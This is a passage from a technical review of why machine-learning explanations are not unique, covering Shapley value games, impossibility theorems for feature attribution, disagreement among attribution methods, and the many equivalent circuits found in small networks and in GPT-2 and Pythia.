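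For a fixed w, the orthogonality conditions are a normalisation. All the decompositions describe the same function, so querying the model cannot show that one is better than another. Quoting an effect without its w can mislead, just as quoting a percentage change in temperature without the scale can. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right w is the true distribution of the data, but analysts seldom know this distribution and must estimate it. When Lengerich and colleagues trained a model to imitate COMPAS, the strength of its main effects varied considerably with the estimate.

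### Shapley values and the choice of game

The functional ANOVA lists interactions separately. Anyone who wants a single number for each input must also divide the interactions, and the most popular way to do so is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. A game here is a rule that assigns a value v(S) to every group S of players. Let the n players join one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that the player adds on joining:

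φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all groups S without player i.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the value of the full group minus the value of the empty one.
- *Symmetry*: two players who always add the same amount get the same credit.
- *Dummy*: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
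- *Linearity*: when two games are added together, so are the credits.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof. In a game that has value 1 if everyone in some group T is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy property gives players outside T no credit, and symmetry and efficiency give each member of T an equal share. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the credits in all other games.

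To apply this to a model, analysts treat the inputs as players and take v(S) to be the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. But a model needs a value for every input, so analysts must fill in the missing ones. The *conditional* game averages the prediction over cases that share the known values. The *marginal* game keeps the known values and draws the missing ones from the whole population, ignoring any connection between known and missing inputs.

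*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the games on a model that returns its first input, f = x₁. The second input always equals the first, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the inputs is 0.5.

| Game | v(neither) | v(x₁ known) | v(x₂ known) | v(both) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
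| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional game gives half the credit to x₂, which the model ignores. This doesn't violate the dummy property, because x₂ contributes to the game by revealing x₁. Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal game because they want to know how each input affects the program's output. That is a causal question, and setting an input by intervention breaks its statistical dependence on the other inputs.

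Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that someone who checks a model for fairness with the conditional game might conclude that the model uses a variable it ignores. Their linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten inputs, yet the conditional game gave those inputs credit. They also describe a third option, which fills in missing inputs from a single reference case. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a reference of (0, 0) gives each input a credit of 0.5, but a reference of (1, 0) gives all the credit to x₂. They say the variety of games makes Shapley's uniqueness result "meaningless". That is too strong, because the theorem still determines the credits once the analyst has chosen a game, though it doesn't determine which game to choose.

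The marginal game also has a drawback, because it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, just as the shuffling in Fisher and colleagues' measure of reliance does. Papers still differ on which game to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional game as standard, while *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the marginal one and attributes the same choice to TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models. Much of the dispute disappears if analysts say what they want to know. The marginal game is suited to identifying which inputs the model uses, and the conditional game to identifying which inputs carry information about its predictions.

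Both games give the pair of inputs a total of 0.5, and would still do so if the model added some function of an independent third input. As with the two coefficients in the lending example, only the sum is determined, not how it divides between the two inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a related argument for crediting groups of inputs, and proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some very simple functions of correlated inputs.

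### What the credits cannot reveal

People often read an attribution as an answer to a different question. A rejected applicant whose income received a large positive credit may infer that a higher income would have raised the score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot support such inferences without further assumptions about the model. The family contains every method with two properties:

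- *Completeness*: the credits sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline set of cases.
- *Linearity*, in a weaker sense than Shapley's: if a model merely adds up separate functions of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function.

SHAP, the usual software version of Shapley values, belongs to this family. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference case to the actual one. Plain gradients don't belong to it, and neither does LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near the case being explained.

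The problem arises even with one input. Suppose the applicant's income is 1 and the reference income is 0. In model A, the score equals the income. In model B, the score rises by 1.5 per unit of income until income reaches 0.8, then falls by 1 per unit. Both models give the applicant a score of 1 and the reference case a score of 0, so completeness requires that income receive an attribution of 1 in both. But a small rise in income would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

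The general theorem extends this construction. Choose any behaviour near the applicant and any value for the credit. If the class of models is rich enough, it contains a model with exactly that behaviour and that credit. Suppose a user must decide between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", from the credits alone. *Specificity* is the worst-case probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and *sensitivity* is the same for the second. The theorem states that

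specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof requires the baseline to include cases outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class to include models that can bend there. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models cannot and so escape the theorem.

This is a worst-case result, so it might not apply to networks trained on real data. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if increasing an input would raise the output more than decreasing it would, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The networks were fairly small, but the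 results suggest that the problem also occurs in networks trained on real data. The results don't count against using SHAP for what completeness describes, which is accounting for the difference between one prediction and the average.

### Asking the model directly

The applicant's question has a definite answer, and anyone with access to the model can find it by raising the income and computing the score again. A broader question may take more queries. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes at all when an input rises by up to 0.05, but need to detect only changes of at least 0.01. Suppose also that the output never changes by more than the input does. If the output changes by 0.01 anywhere in the range, it must then differ from its original value over at least a fifth of the range, so the probability that eleven random queries all miss the change is at most 0.8¹¹, or about 9%.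 If the output never changes, the queries cannot falsely detect a change.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a similar test for ten inputs at once, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to detect a change more than 90% of the time. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the guarantee depends on knowing how steeply the model's output can change. The gradient alone is enough for a small enough change to one input. In each case the user must specify which inputs change, by how much, and what counts as an effect.

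### How often do attribution methods disagree?

Practitioners rarely frame their questions so precisely, and many run several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP agreed well when both gave credit to patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that gave credit to single pixels had a correlation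 of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed users pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve the conflict. In 86% of responses, users either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

In some of these disagreements, neither method is wrong. For the model 2x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 10, the gradient is (2, 1), so x₁ ranks first. Multiplying each component of the gradient by its input gives (2, 10), so x₂ ranks first. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input, while the product measures how much each term contributes to the total. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between plain and smoothed gradients, and between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, but strong disagreement across these two groups, as one would expect if the groups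 were measuring different quantities.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore regard "which method is correct?" as usually ill-posed. They trace attributions to five choices, including how to represent a missing input and what to use as a reference, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, focus on how to share out interactions and which distribution to use for missing inputs, both discussed above. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with independent fair inputs, x₁ gets 0.25 if we count only its main effect, 0.375 if we add half the interaction, as the Shapley value does, and 0.5 if we add all of it.

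Herbinger and colleagues look for parts of the input space where these choices make little difference. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, so they analyse working days and other days separately. After three rounds of splitting, which create at most eight regions, between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement remained. Within such a region, an analyst can report an attribution without having to justify choosing one convention over the others. The method works best when effects change abruptly, because effects that change smoothly may need so many regions that the explanation is no longer simple.

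### Testing attributions with the Rashomon set

Attributions can also disagree when analysts keep the attribution method and change the model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, applied SHAP to models that made the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the two models' rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. Disagreement was more common between models of different types, such as trees and linear models. The models agreed on yes-or-no decisions but may have differed in the scores behind them.

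When two good models receive different attributions, either the models work differently or the attribution method has created the difference. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, try to tell these apart. Metamorphic testing is used when nobody knows the correct output of a program, and it checks whether the program's outputs are related as they should be. For example, adding a filter to a search should never produce more results. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. They then changed the models' inputs and checked five relations between the attributions and the resulting predictions. The table gives the rate of violations.

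| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the top-ranked input moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top input, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top inputs, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
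| Changing an input with almost no credit has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Changing the top two inputs moves the prediction in proportion to their credits | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The second and third relations compare two good models, so testing them requires a Rashomon set. SHAP ranked different inputs highest for the two models in 10% to 12% of comparisons, and in most of those cases the models did not show the matching difference in behaviour. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences are often artefacts of the attribution method. If so, the range of attributions across good models may overstate how much the models differ.

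However, a violation does not always mean that the attribution is wrong. In a linear model, the marginal game credits an input with its coefficient times its distance from its average. An input at exactly its average value gets zero credit, however large its coefficient, so changing it will break the fourth relation even though the Shapley value is exact. The tests measure whether attributions predict the response to a change, and Bilodeau and colleagues found no guarantee that they do. Spieker and colleagues treat a violation as a reason to investigate, and note that changing one input at a time can create unrealistic cases. They also tested only 50 inputs per dataset, and all the models that qualified were built from decision trees.

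Agreement between explanations can also mislead. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between TreeSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP and LIME as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, though not as proof. But TreeSHAP and the sampling version both estimate Shapley values, which accounts for some of their agreement. In the wine study, LIME ranked the same input first for nearly every pair of models and every test case. Spieker and colleagues could not tell whether that input dominates all 27 models or whether LIME failed to detect differences between them.

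## How many explanations fit a network small enough to check them all?

Running several attribution methods can reveal that they disagree, but not how many other explanations would fit, because each method returns only one. In a tiny network, a researcher can list every candidate explanation and test each one. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to examine mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. They asked whether the field's usual criteria guarantee a unique explanation.

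### Circuits first or algorithms first

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two search strategies. *Where-then-what* begins with a circuit, a subgraph of the network's neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour when it runs by itself. The error of a circuit C in a network f is the share of inputs on which their outputs differ:

error(C) = (number of inputs x with C(x) ≠ f(x)) / (number of inputs)

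A perfect circuit has an error of zero. The researcher then interprets the circuit by giving each neuron a logical role, such as "or" or "and". Activations are decimals, whereas logical values are 0 or 1, so this step needs a mapping from activations to logical values. The mapping is *consistent* if each neuron's translated activation always equals the result of applying its logical role to the translated activations feeding into it.

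One neuron can often be read as computing several different functions. Suppose its activation is 0 for the inputs (0, 0), 0.4 for (0, 1), 0.6 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). If we translate everything above 0.2 as 1 and the rest as 0, the neuron computes "or". With a cut-off of 0.5 it copies the first input, and with a cut-off of 0.8 it computes "and". Later neurons may depend on a distinction that the cut-off removes, which rules out some of these readings. Before that check, six neurons with three readings each have 3⁶ = 729 combined readings.

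*What-then-where* begins with a candidate algorithm and looks for the neurons that implement each of its variables. To test a mapping, the researcher usually runs the network on one input, records the activations of the neurons matched to a variable, and inserts them while the network processes another input. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives a prediction of the network's new output. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps for which this prediction is correct. A perfect mapping has an IIA of 1, and a minimal mapping contains no unnecessary neurons.

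Two explanations count as incompatible here if they attribute the behaviour to different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### One network, two algorithms

The main example in the study is XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It's easy to build an XOR network by hand that has two incompatible explanations. Let the first hidden layer contain neurons a, b and c, let the second contain p and q, and replace any negative activation with 0:

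a = x₁ − x₂, b = x₂ − x₁, c = x₁ + x₂ − 1
p = a + b + c, q = c
output = p − q

| Inputs | a | b | c | p | q | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An analyst studying the second layer can report that p means "at least one input is on", q means "both are on", and the network computes "at least one but not both". An analyst studying the first layer can report that a means "only x₁ is on", b means "only x₂ is on", and the network outputs yes if either is true.

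Both explanations have an IIA of 1 if any output of at least 0.5 counts as a yes. According to the "not both" explanation, copying q = 1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) should change the output from 1 to 0, and it does, because 1 − 1 = 0. According to the "only one" explanation, copying a = 1 from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (1, 1) should change the output from 0 to 1, and it does, because p rises to 2 while q stays at 1. Neuron c adds the same amount to p and q, so it cancels out and the output always equals a + b.

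The explanations differ on whether q matters. In the explanation "at least one but not both", q supplies the "not both", but a, b and p form a perfect circuit without it. Ablation doesn't settle this either. Removing q alone makes the network answer 1 for (1, 1), which suggests that q is essential. But removing c and q together changes no answer, so q seems superfluous.

A longer, correct explanation could reconcile the two, with the first layer sorting the inputs into cases and the second layer regrouping them. But a researcher who has found either of the shorter explanations already has a perfect score and no reason to keep looking.

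### Counting the explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and enumerated its explanations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. For what-then-where, they tried only two candidate algorithms, which together had 159 perfect minimal mappings.

All 85 circuits agree with the network on each of XOR's four possible inputs, so they tie exactly, and neither a tolerance for slightly worse predictions nor sampling error can explain the ties.

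Running the circuits on inputs far from the training data, such as (0, 10), can fail to distinguish them. The hand-built network and the circuit made of a, b and p both output the distance between x₁ and x₂ for any two numbers, so both return 10 for (0, 10). Comparing their outputs therefore cannot show whether c and q belong in the explanation.

Circuits in trained networks often do behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, but the best circuit can depend on the test, since one may handle noise better while another extrapolates better. Their behaviour on such inputs may also be poor evidence about the task, because training never determined what the network should do there. Intervening on internal activations can distinguish some of the circuits that still tie, but even then, several ways of connecting the same neurons may score equally well.

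The 159 mappings are a more troubling result than the 85 circuits. Circuit error compares only outputs, so a critic could reasonably blame the 85 circuits on a weak criterion. The mappings passed IIA, an interventional test that is much more demanding.

### What changes the count

Wider networks had far more explanations. The table gives the median counts that Méloux and colleagues found for the narrowest and widest networks.

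| | Layers of 2 neurons | Layers of 5 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretations of perfect circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, presumably because it had fewer spare neurons. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to classify images of digits, searched its last layers, and found 3,209 circuits that met their criterion.

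*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, studied when equivalent circuits arise by training small networks on logical tasks. It again found many more equivalent circuits in wider layers. It also tried two ways of making networks sparser: penalising large weights, which pushes many weights to zero, and discouraging neurons from duplicating each other's weights. Neither was more than weakly correlated with uniqueness. This is disappointing, since a sparser network would seem to have less room for alternatives.

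Task complexity was a strong predictor. Networks that learned simpler tasks collapsed to a single causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. This fits the drop Méloux and colleagues saw when networks had more to learn. It also suggests that a network can have many circuits without having many mechanisms.

Separately trained networks can also differ in the size of their circuits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. They then tested every set of hidden units in each network by swapping in activations from another sequence and checking whether the answer changed accordingly. The smallest set that passed at least 90% of the time had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 networks and four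 units in the remaining one.

### Too many or too few?

The figure of 45,500 probably overstates the number of explanations that really differ. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that circuits are bound to be non-unique unless they have to be minimal, because anyone can add a component that contributes nothing to the output. In the hand-built network, three sets of neurons are perfect circuits: a, b and p; the same three with q, which is then always 0; and the whole network. Counting these as three explanations overstates how much they differ.

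Requiring a minimal circuit would help, but "minimal" has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four of them and illustrate them with a network of six components whose outputs combine by XOR:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

Duplicates cancel, so the whole network returns x₂. Sixteen of its 64 subsets also return x₂ for every input. The last column below shows how many of those 16 meet each definition.

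| Definition | Requirement | Example | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₆ | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No perfect circuit has fewer components | v₁ | 1 |

The strictest definition gives a unique answer here, but in other networks several circuits may tie for the smallest size. None of the five subset-minimal circuits is just another one with extra parts added. The circuit v₁ uses x₂ directly, while v₂ and v₄ recover it by combining x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. Size alone does not settle whether the smaller circuit is the better explanation.

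Even minimal explanations can be near-duplicates. There were only two candidate algorithms, so at least 80 of the 159 minimal mappings must share one. The mappings therefore differ mostly in where they place the algorithm, not in what it does. If one layer copies a value from the layer before, a variable can be matched to either neuron, and few people would call the two mappings rival theories of the network. The difference matters more to someone who wants to edit the network, because changing the later copy doesn't affect anything that reads the earlier one.

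Counting explanations in a principled way requires first deciding which differences between them are harmless, as econometricians do when they choose a normalisation. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if all the possible ways of implementing them are equivalent. Grouping explanations by a rule like this could greatly reduce the totals, but a network like the hand-built one would still have more than one explanation unless the rule also treated "at least one but not both" and "only x₁ or only x₂" as the same algorithm.

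The counts are too low in other respects. They cover only two of the many algorithms that compute XOR, and each additional algorithm could add more mappings. Méloux and colleagues also counted only perfect explanations, whereas researchers who study large networks accept circuits that reproduce most of the behaviour. Restricting variables to whole neurons excludes further possible explanations. For example, we could replace two activations with their sum and difference and adjust the next layer to compensate, without changing the network's behaviour. There are infinitely many such changes of basis.

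The exact totals therefore mean little. The finding that networks rarely had just one minimal mapping is more robust, because idle components cannot explain it.

### Do tiny networks tell us about large ones?

A single counterexample in a tiny network, such as an XOR network, is enough to refute the claim that the standard criteria guarantee a unique explanation. The criteria should also work best in tiny networks, because the researcher knows the function and can test everything.

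It is harder to infer how often explanations fail to be unique in large networks. In the small experiments, width raised the number of explanations and learning more tasks lowered it. Large networks are wide and also learn a huge number of tasks, and we can't tell from the small experiments which effect would be larger. The choice of components also matters. In language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) often found non-overlapping groups of neurons that could each change an answer, while He and colleagues found exactly one sufficient pair of larger components in each of five models.

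Nobody can check every possible explanation of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Its 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets on their own, or about 2 × 10⁴³. That is too many to test, so He and colleagues could test every subset of only the 14 most influential heads, 16,384 subsets in all.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves limits on how much a cleverer search can help. Deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on even one input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case without its running time growing faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. The problem is harder still if the circuit must work on all inputs, and it remains hard for networks with few layers. Counting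 the circuits, which a test of uniqueness would ideally do, is also intractable.

These are worst-case results, so some trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the single-input problem into a standard logic problem that has good solvers. They also give a fast algorithm for finding a quasi-minimal circuit, but quasi-minimality is the weakest definition in the table, and all 16 perfect circuits in the six-component example satisfy it.

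Many practical methods resemble a greedy search, which tries removing one component at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the output unchanged. In the six-component network, this search removes v₆ and then stops, because removing any one of the other five would change the output. It returns a five-component circuit, although v₁ alone would produce the same output, and it does not show that any other circuit exists.

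## Does a language model have one circuit for each task?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers who have found one can make their next search avoid it. The usual test case is *indirect object identification* (IOI), a task that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers count the answer as correct if the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", so guessing scores 50%. The repeated name comes second in the opening pair in half of the prompts, as it does here, and first in the rest.

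### How automated methods pick a circuit

Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads and an MLP, a block that processes the information at each word position separately. Each of these components reads a shared running total of what earlier components have added, then adds its own output. Researchers draw this as a graph, with an edge from every component to each later one that can read its output. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, and a circuit is a subset of them.

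Automated methods differ in how they select edges. ACDC is a greedy search that works backwards from the output and keeps an edge only if cutting it changes the model's predictions by more than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of cutting each edge, then keeps the edges with the largest effects. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP attach an adjustable switch to every edge and use gradient descent to find settings that preserve the behaviour with few edges switched on.

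The methods also differ in what a cut edge carries. ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning normally replace its signal with the signal from a different prompt. DiscoGP sets the signal to zero, so a DiscoGP circuit has to work without any signal from the rest of the network.

### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used DiscoGP to find one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The second search minimised

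fidelity loss + a · sparsity loss + b · completeness loss + c · overlap loss,

where a, b and c are adjustable weights. The fidelity loss is low when the circuit gives the right answers, the sparsity loss when few edges are on, and the completeness loss when the network cannot do the task without the circuit. The new term is

overlap loss = (1/|E|) Σ pₑ, summed over every edge e in the first circuit,

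where |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph and pₑ, between 0 and 1, is how far the switch for edge e is turned on.

The search produced two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, which both answer every IOI prompt correctly. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. The circuits differ mainly in which connections they keep. Each includes about 70% of the model's components, and 64% of the components that appear in either circuit appear in both. Without the penalty, the circuits from two searches with different random starts overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other benchmarks, which tested grammatical agreement and the documentation of Python functions, Chen and colleagues found pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91% and overlaps of 5% to 11%.

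They then ran 20 searches for IOI. The resulting circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, and the average edge appeared in only two or three circuits, so the circuits varied considerably. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, but that figure exaggerates the variety, because even an edge that each search has an 80% chance of selecting has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20.

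Some of the variety arises because the search uses a loose criterion. Edge Pruning can require a circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, or only to choose the right name. Any two of the IOI circuits overlapped by at least 34% when they had to match all the probabilities, but the lowest overlap was 6.4% when they only had to choose the right name. A stricter criterion therefore narrows the set of acceptable circuits, though not to a single one.

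### A core of three edges

The model answers over 90% of IOI prompts correctly using only the 11 shared edges. Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest part of these edges that still performed well and found a chain of three, which runs from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head in the eleventh layer, then to the output. Using only this chain, the model is right 86.7% of the time.

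Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, because cutting any one of them from the full network leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more. However, cutting any two reduces it to about 31%, well below chance. In the chain by itself, every edge is essential, because cutting any one disconnects the input from the output. Removing all three edges from the circuits found earlier reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, and when the researchers barred the search from using these edges, it found no circuit above 80%. But the search succeeded without them when the researchers treated the two name orders as separate tasks, which is their best evidence against an essential core.

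The chain probably doesn't show how GPT-2 normally chooses a name. It supplies the content that the head passes on, but not the signals that determine where the head attends, so the head cannot single out one name. The head may instead do something cruder, such as lowering the score of every word it attends to, which would lower "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice.

### Why many selections of edges can work

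Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when low-overlap circuits exist. They treat the score of each possible answer as a sum of contributions from the edges. Suppose six edges add 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −3 to Mary's lead over John, so Mary leads by 6 in the full network. The edges worth 4 and 1 form a circuit in which Mary leads by 5, and so do the edges worth 3 and 2. These two circuits share no edges, but both output "Mary".

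The general argument has four steps:

1. Near the network's normal state, each edge adds a fixed amount to each answer's score on each prompt, apart from a small error. The effect of a circuit is the sum over its edges.
2. The number of possible circuits is enormous, because there are E!/(s!(E − s)!) ways to choose s edges from E.
3. The sums lie within a limited range. Divide that range into small cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits fall into the same cell and have nearly equal sums. If there are many more circuits than cells, two circuits in the same cell must also have few edges in common.
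4. Small changes in the scores don't change the answer. If the full network's preferred answer leads by γ, it stays ahead as long as every score moves by less than γ/2.

The third step shows only that two circuits agree with each other. They could agree on wrong answers, so the proof has to assume that both stay close enough to the full network. The counting condition also gets harder to satisfy as the number of prompts grows, because each prompt multiplies the number of cells. The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP, for a total of 156 in GPT-2 small. Even with two cells per prompt, 156 prompts would create more cells than there are circuits of any given size. The theorem therefore explains how low-overlap circuits could be common, but it doesn't guarantee that GPT-2 contains them, and the evidence that it does comes from the circuits themselves.

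The six-edge example also gives a reason to doubt that circuits such as 4 + 1 and 3 + 2 are separate mechanisms. In the full network, all six edges contribute to one total, and each pair may be just a sample of it.

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that different circuits can be samples of the same computation. (Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.) They chose a task that doesn't depend on what the words mean. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common in the training data, and in a fifth condition sampled them according to their natural frequency. For each condition, they used ACDC to extract three circuits from each of five open language models in the Pythia family, with between 70 million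 and 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common words differ in structure but seem to function similarly. In every model, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were larger. To test whether these differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. Specialised edges should mostly have helped the condition they came from, but the added edges raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much, and without the shared edges they achieved nothing. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern *phantom specialization*.

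In the models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The edges found in all five recovered much less, only 14% in the largest model. A strict intersection can therefore miss most of what a group of circuits has in common.

Whole circuits did not always transfer as well. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, where rarer words did not consistently produce larger circuits, the circuits for more common words transferred better in four of the five models.

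They also tested the models without circuits, by copying the internal state at the final word from a run on one band into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. These figures come from the layer where copying worked best, which was late in the network. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the test is better evidence of how it stores an answer than of how it computes one.

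To check that the circuit tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) on a task with two rules. One cue meant the network had to copy an answer from the prompt, and another meant it had to ignore the prompt and recall an answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, removing a group of attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and removing a group of MLPs impaired recall but not copying. The circuit tests detected the difference in all six.

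| Comparison | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Help from condition-specific edges in other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequency, five Pythia models | 0.39 to 0.79 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 81% to 97% |
| Copying and recall, six small networks | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The last column gives the effect on other conditions as a percentage of the effect on the edges' own condition. The control shows that the method can distinguish mechanisms as different as copying and recall in small networks. It could still fail to distinguish mechanisms that are more alike, or that compete inside a large language model.

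### Rival mechanisms or interchangeable samples?

Both groups of researchers agree that a single discovered circuit should not be called *the* circuit for a task, but they disagree about why searches find different circuits. Chen and colleagues describe the circuits as competing mechanisms that coexist in the network during normal operation, while Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them as samples from one class of interchangeable subgraphs. Bayat Makou's group thinks networks may also contain several independent routes to an answer, but that its own results show only unstable searches and many ways of selecting edges from one computation. The two studies used different tasks, models and search methods, so neither refutes the other.

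The most direct way to test whether circuits A and B are independent routes is to remove them. If they are independent, the network should still perform the task when either one is removed and fail only when both are. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only the targeted removal of several circuits could provide specific evidence of independent routes.

Chen and colleagues have in effect run half of this test. GPT-2 scores 46% without A, although it still has 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, and it also scores 46% without B. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or the remaining edges interfere with what is left of the other circuit. The first explanation would fit the damage caused by cutting the three-edge core, and it would suggest that A and B are two versions of one mechanism with different additions. The search also made these low scores more likely, because its completeness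 term rewards circuits whose removal disables the network. Cutting only the 1,062 edges unique to A would help distinguish these explanations.

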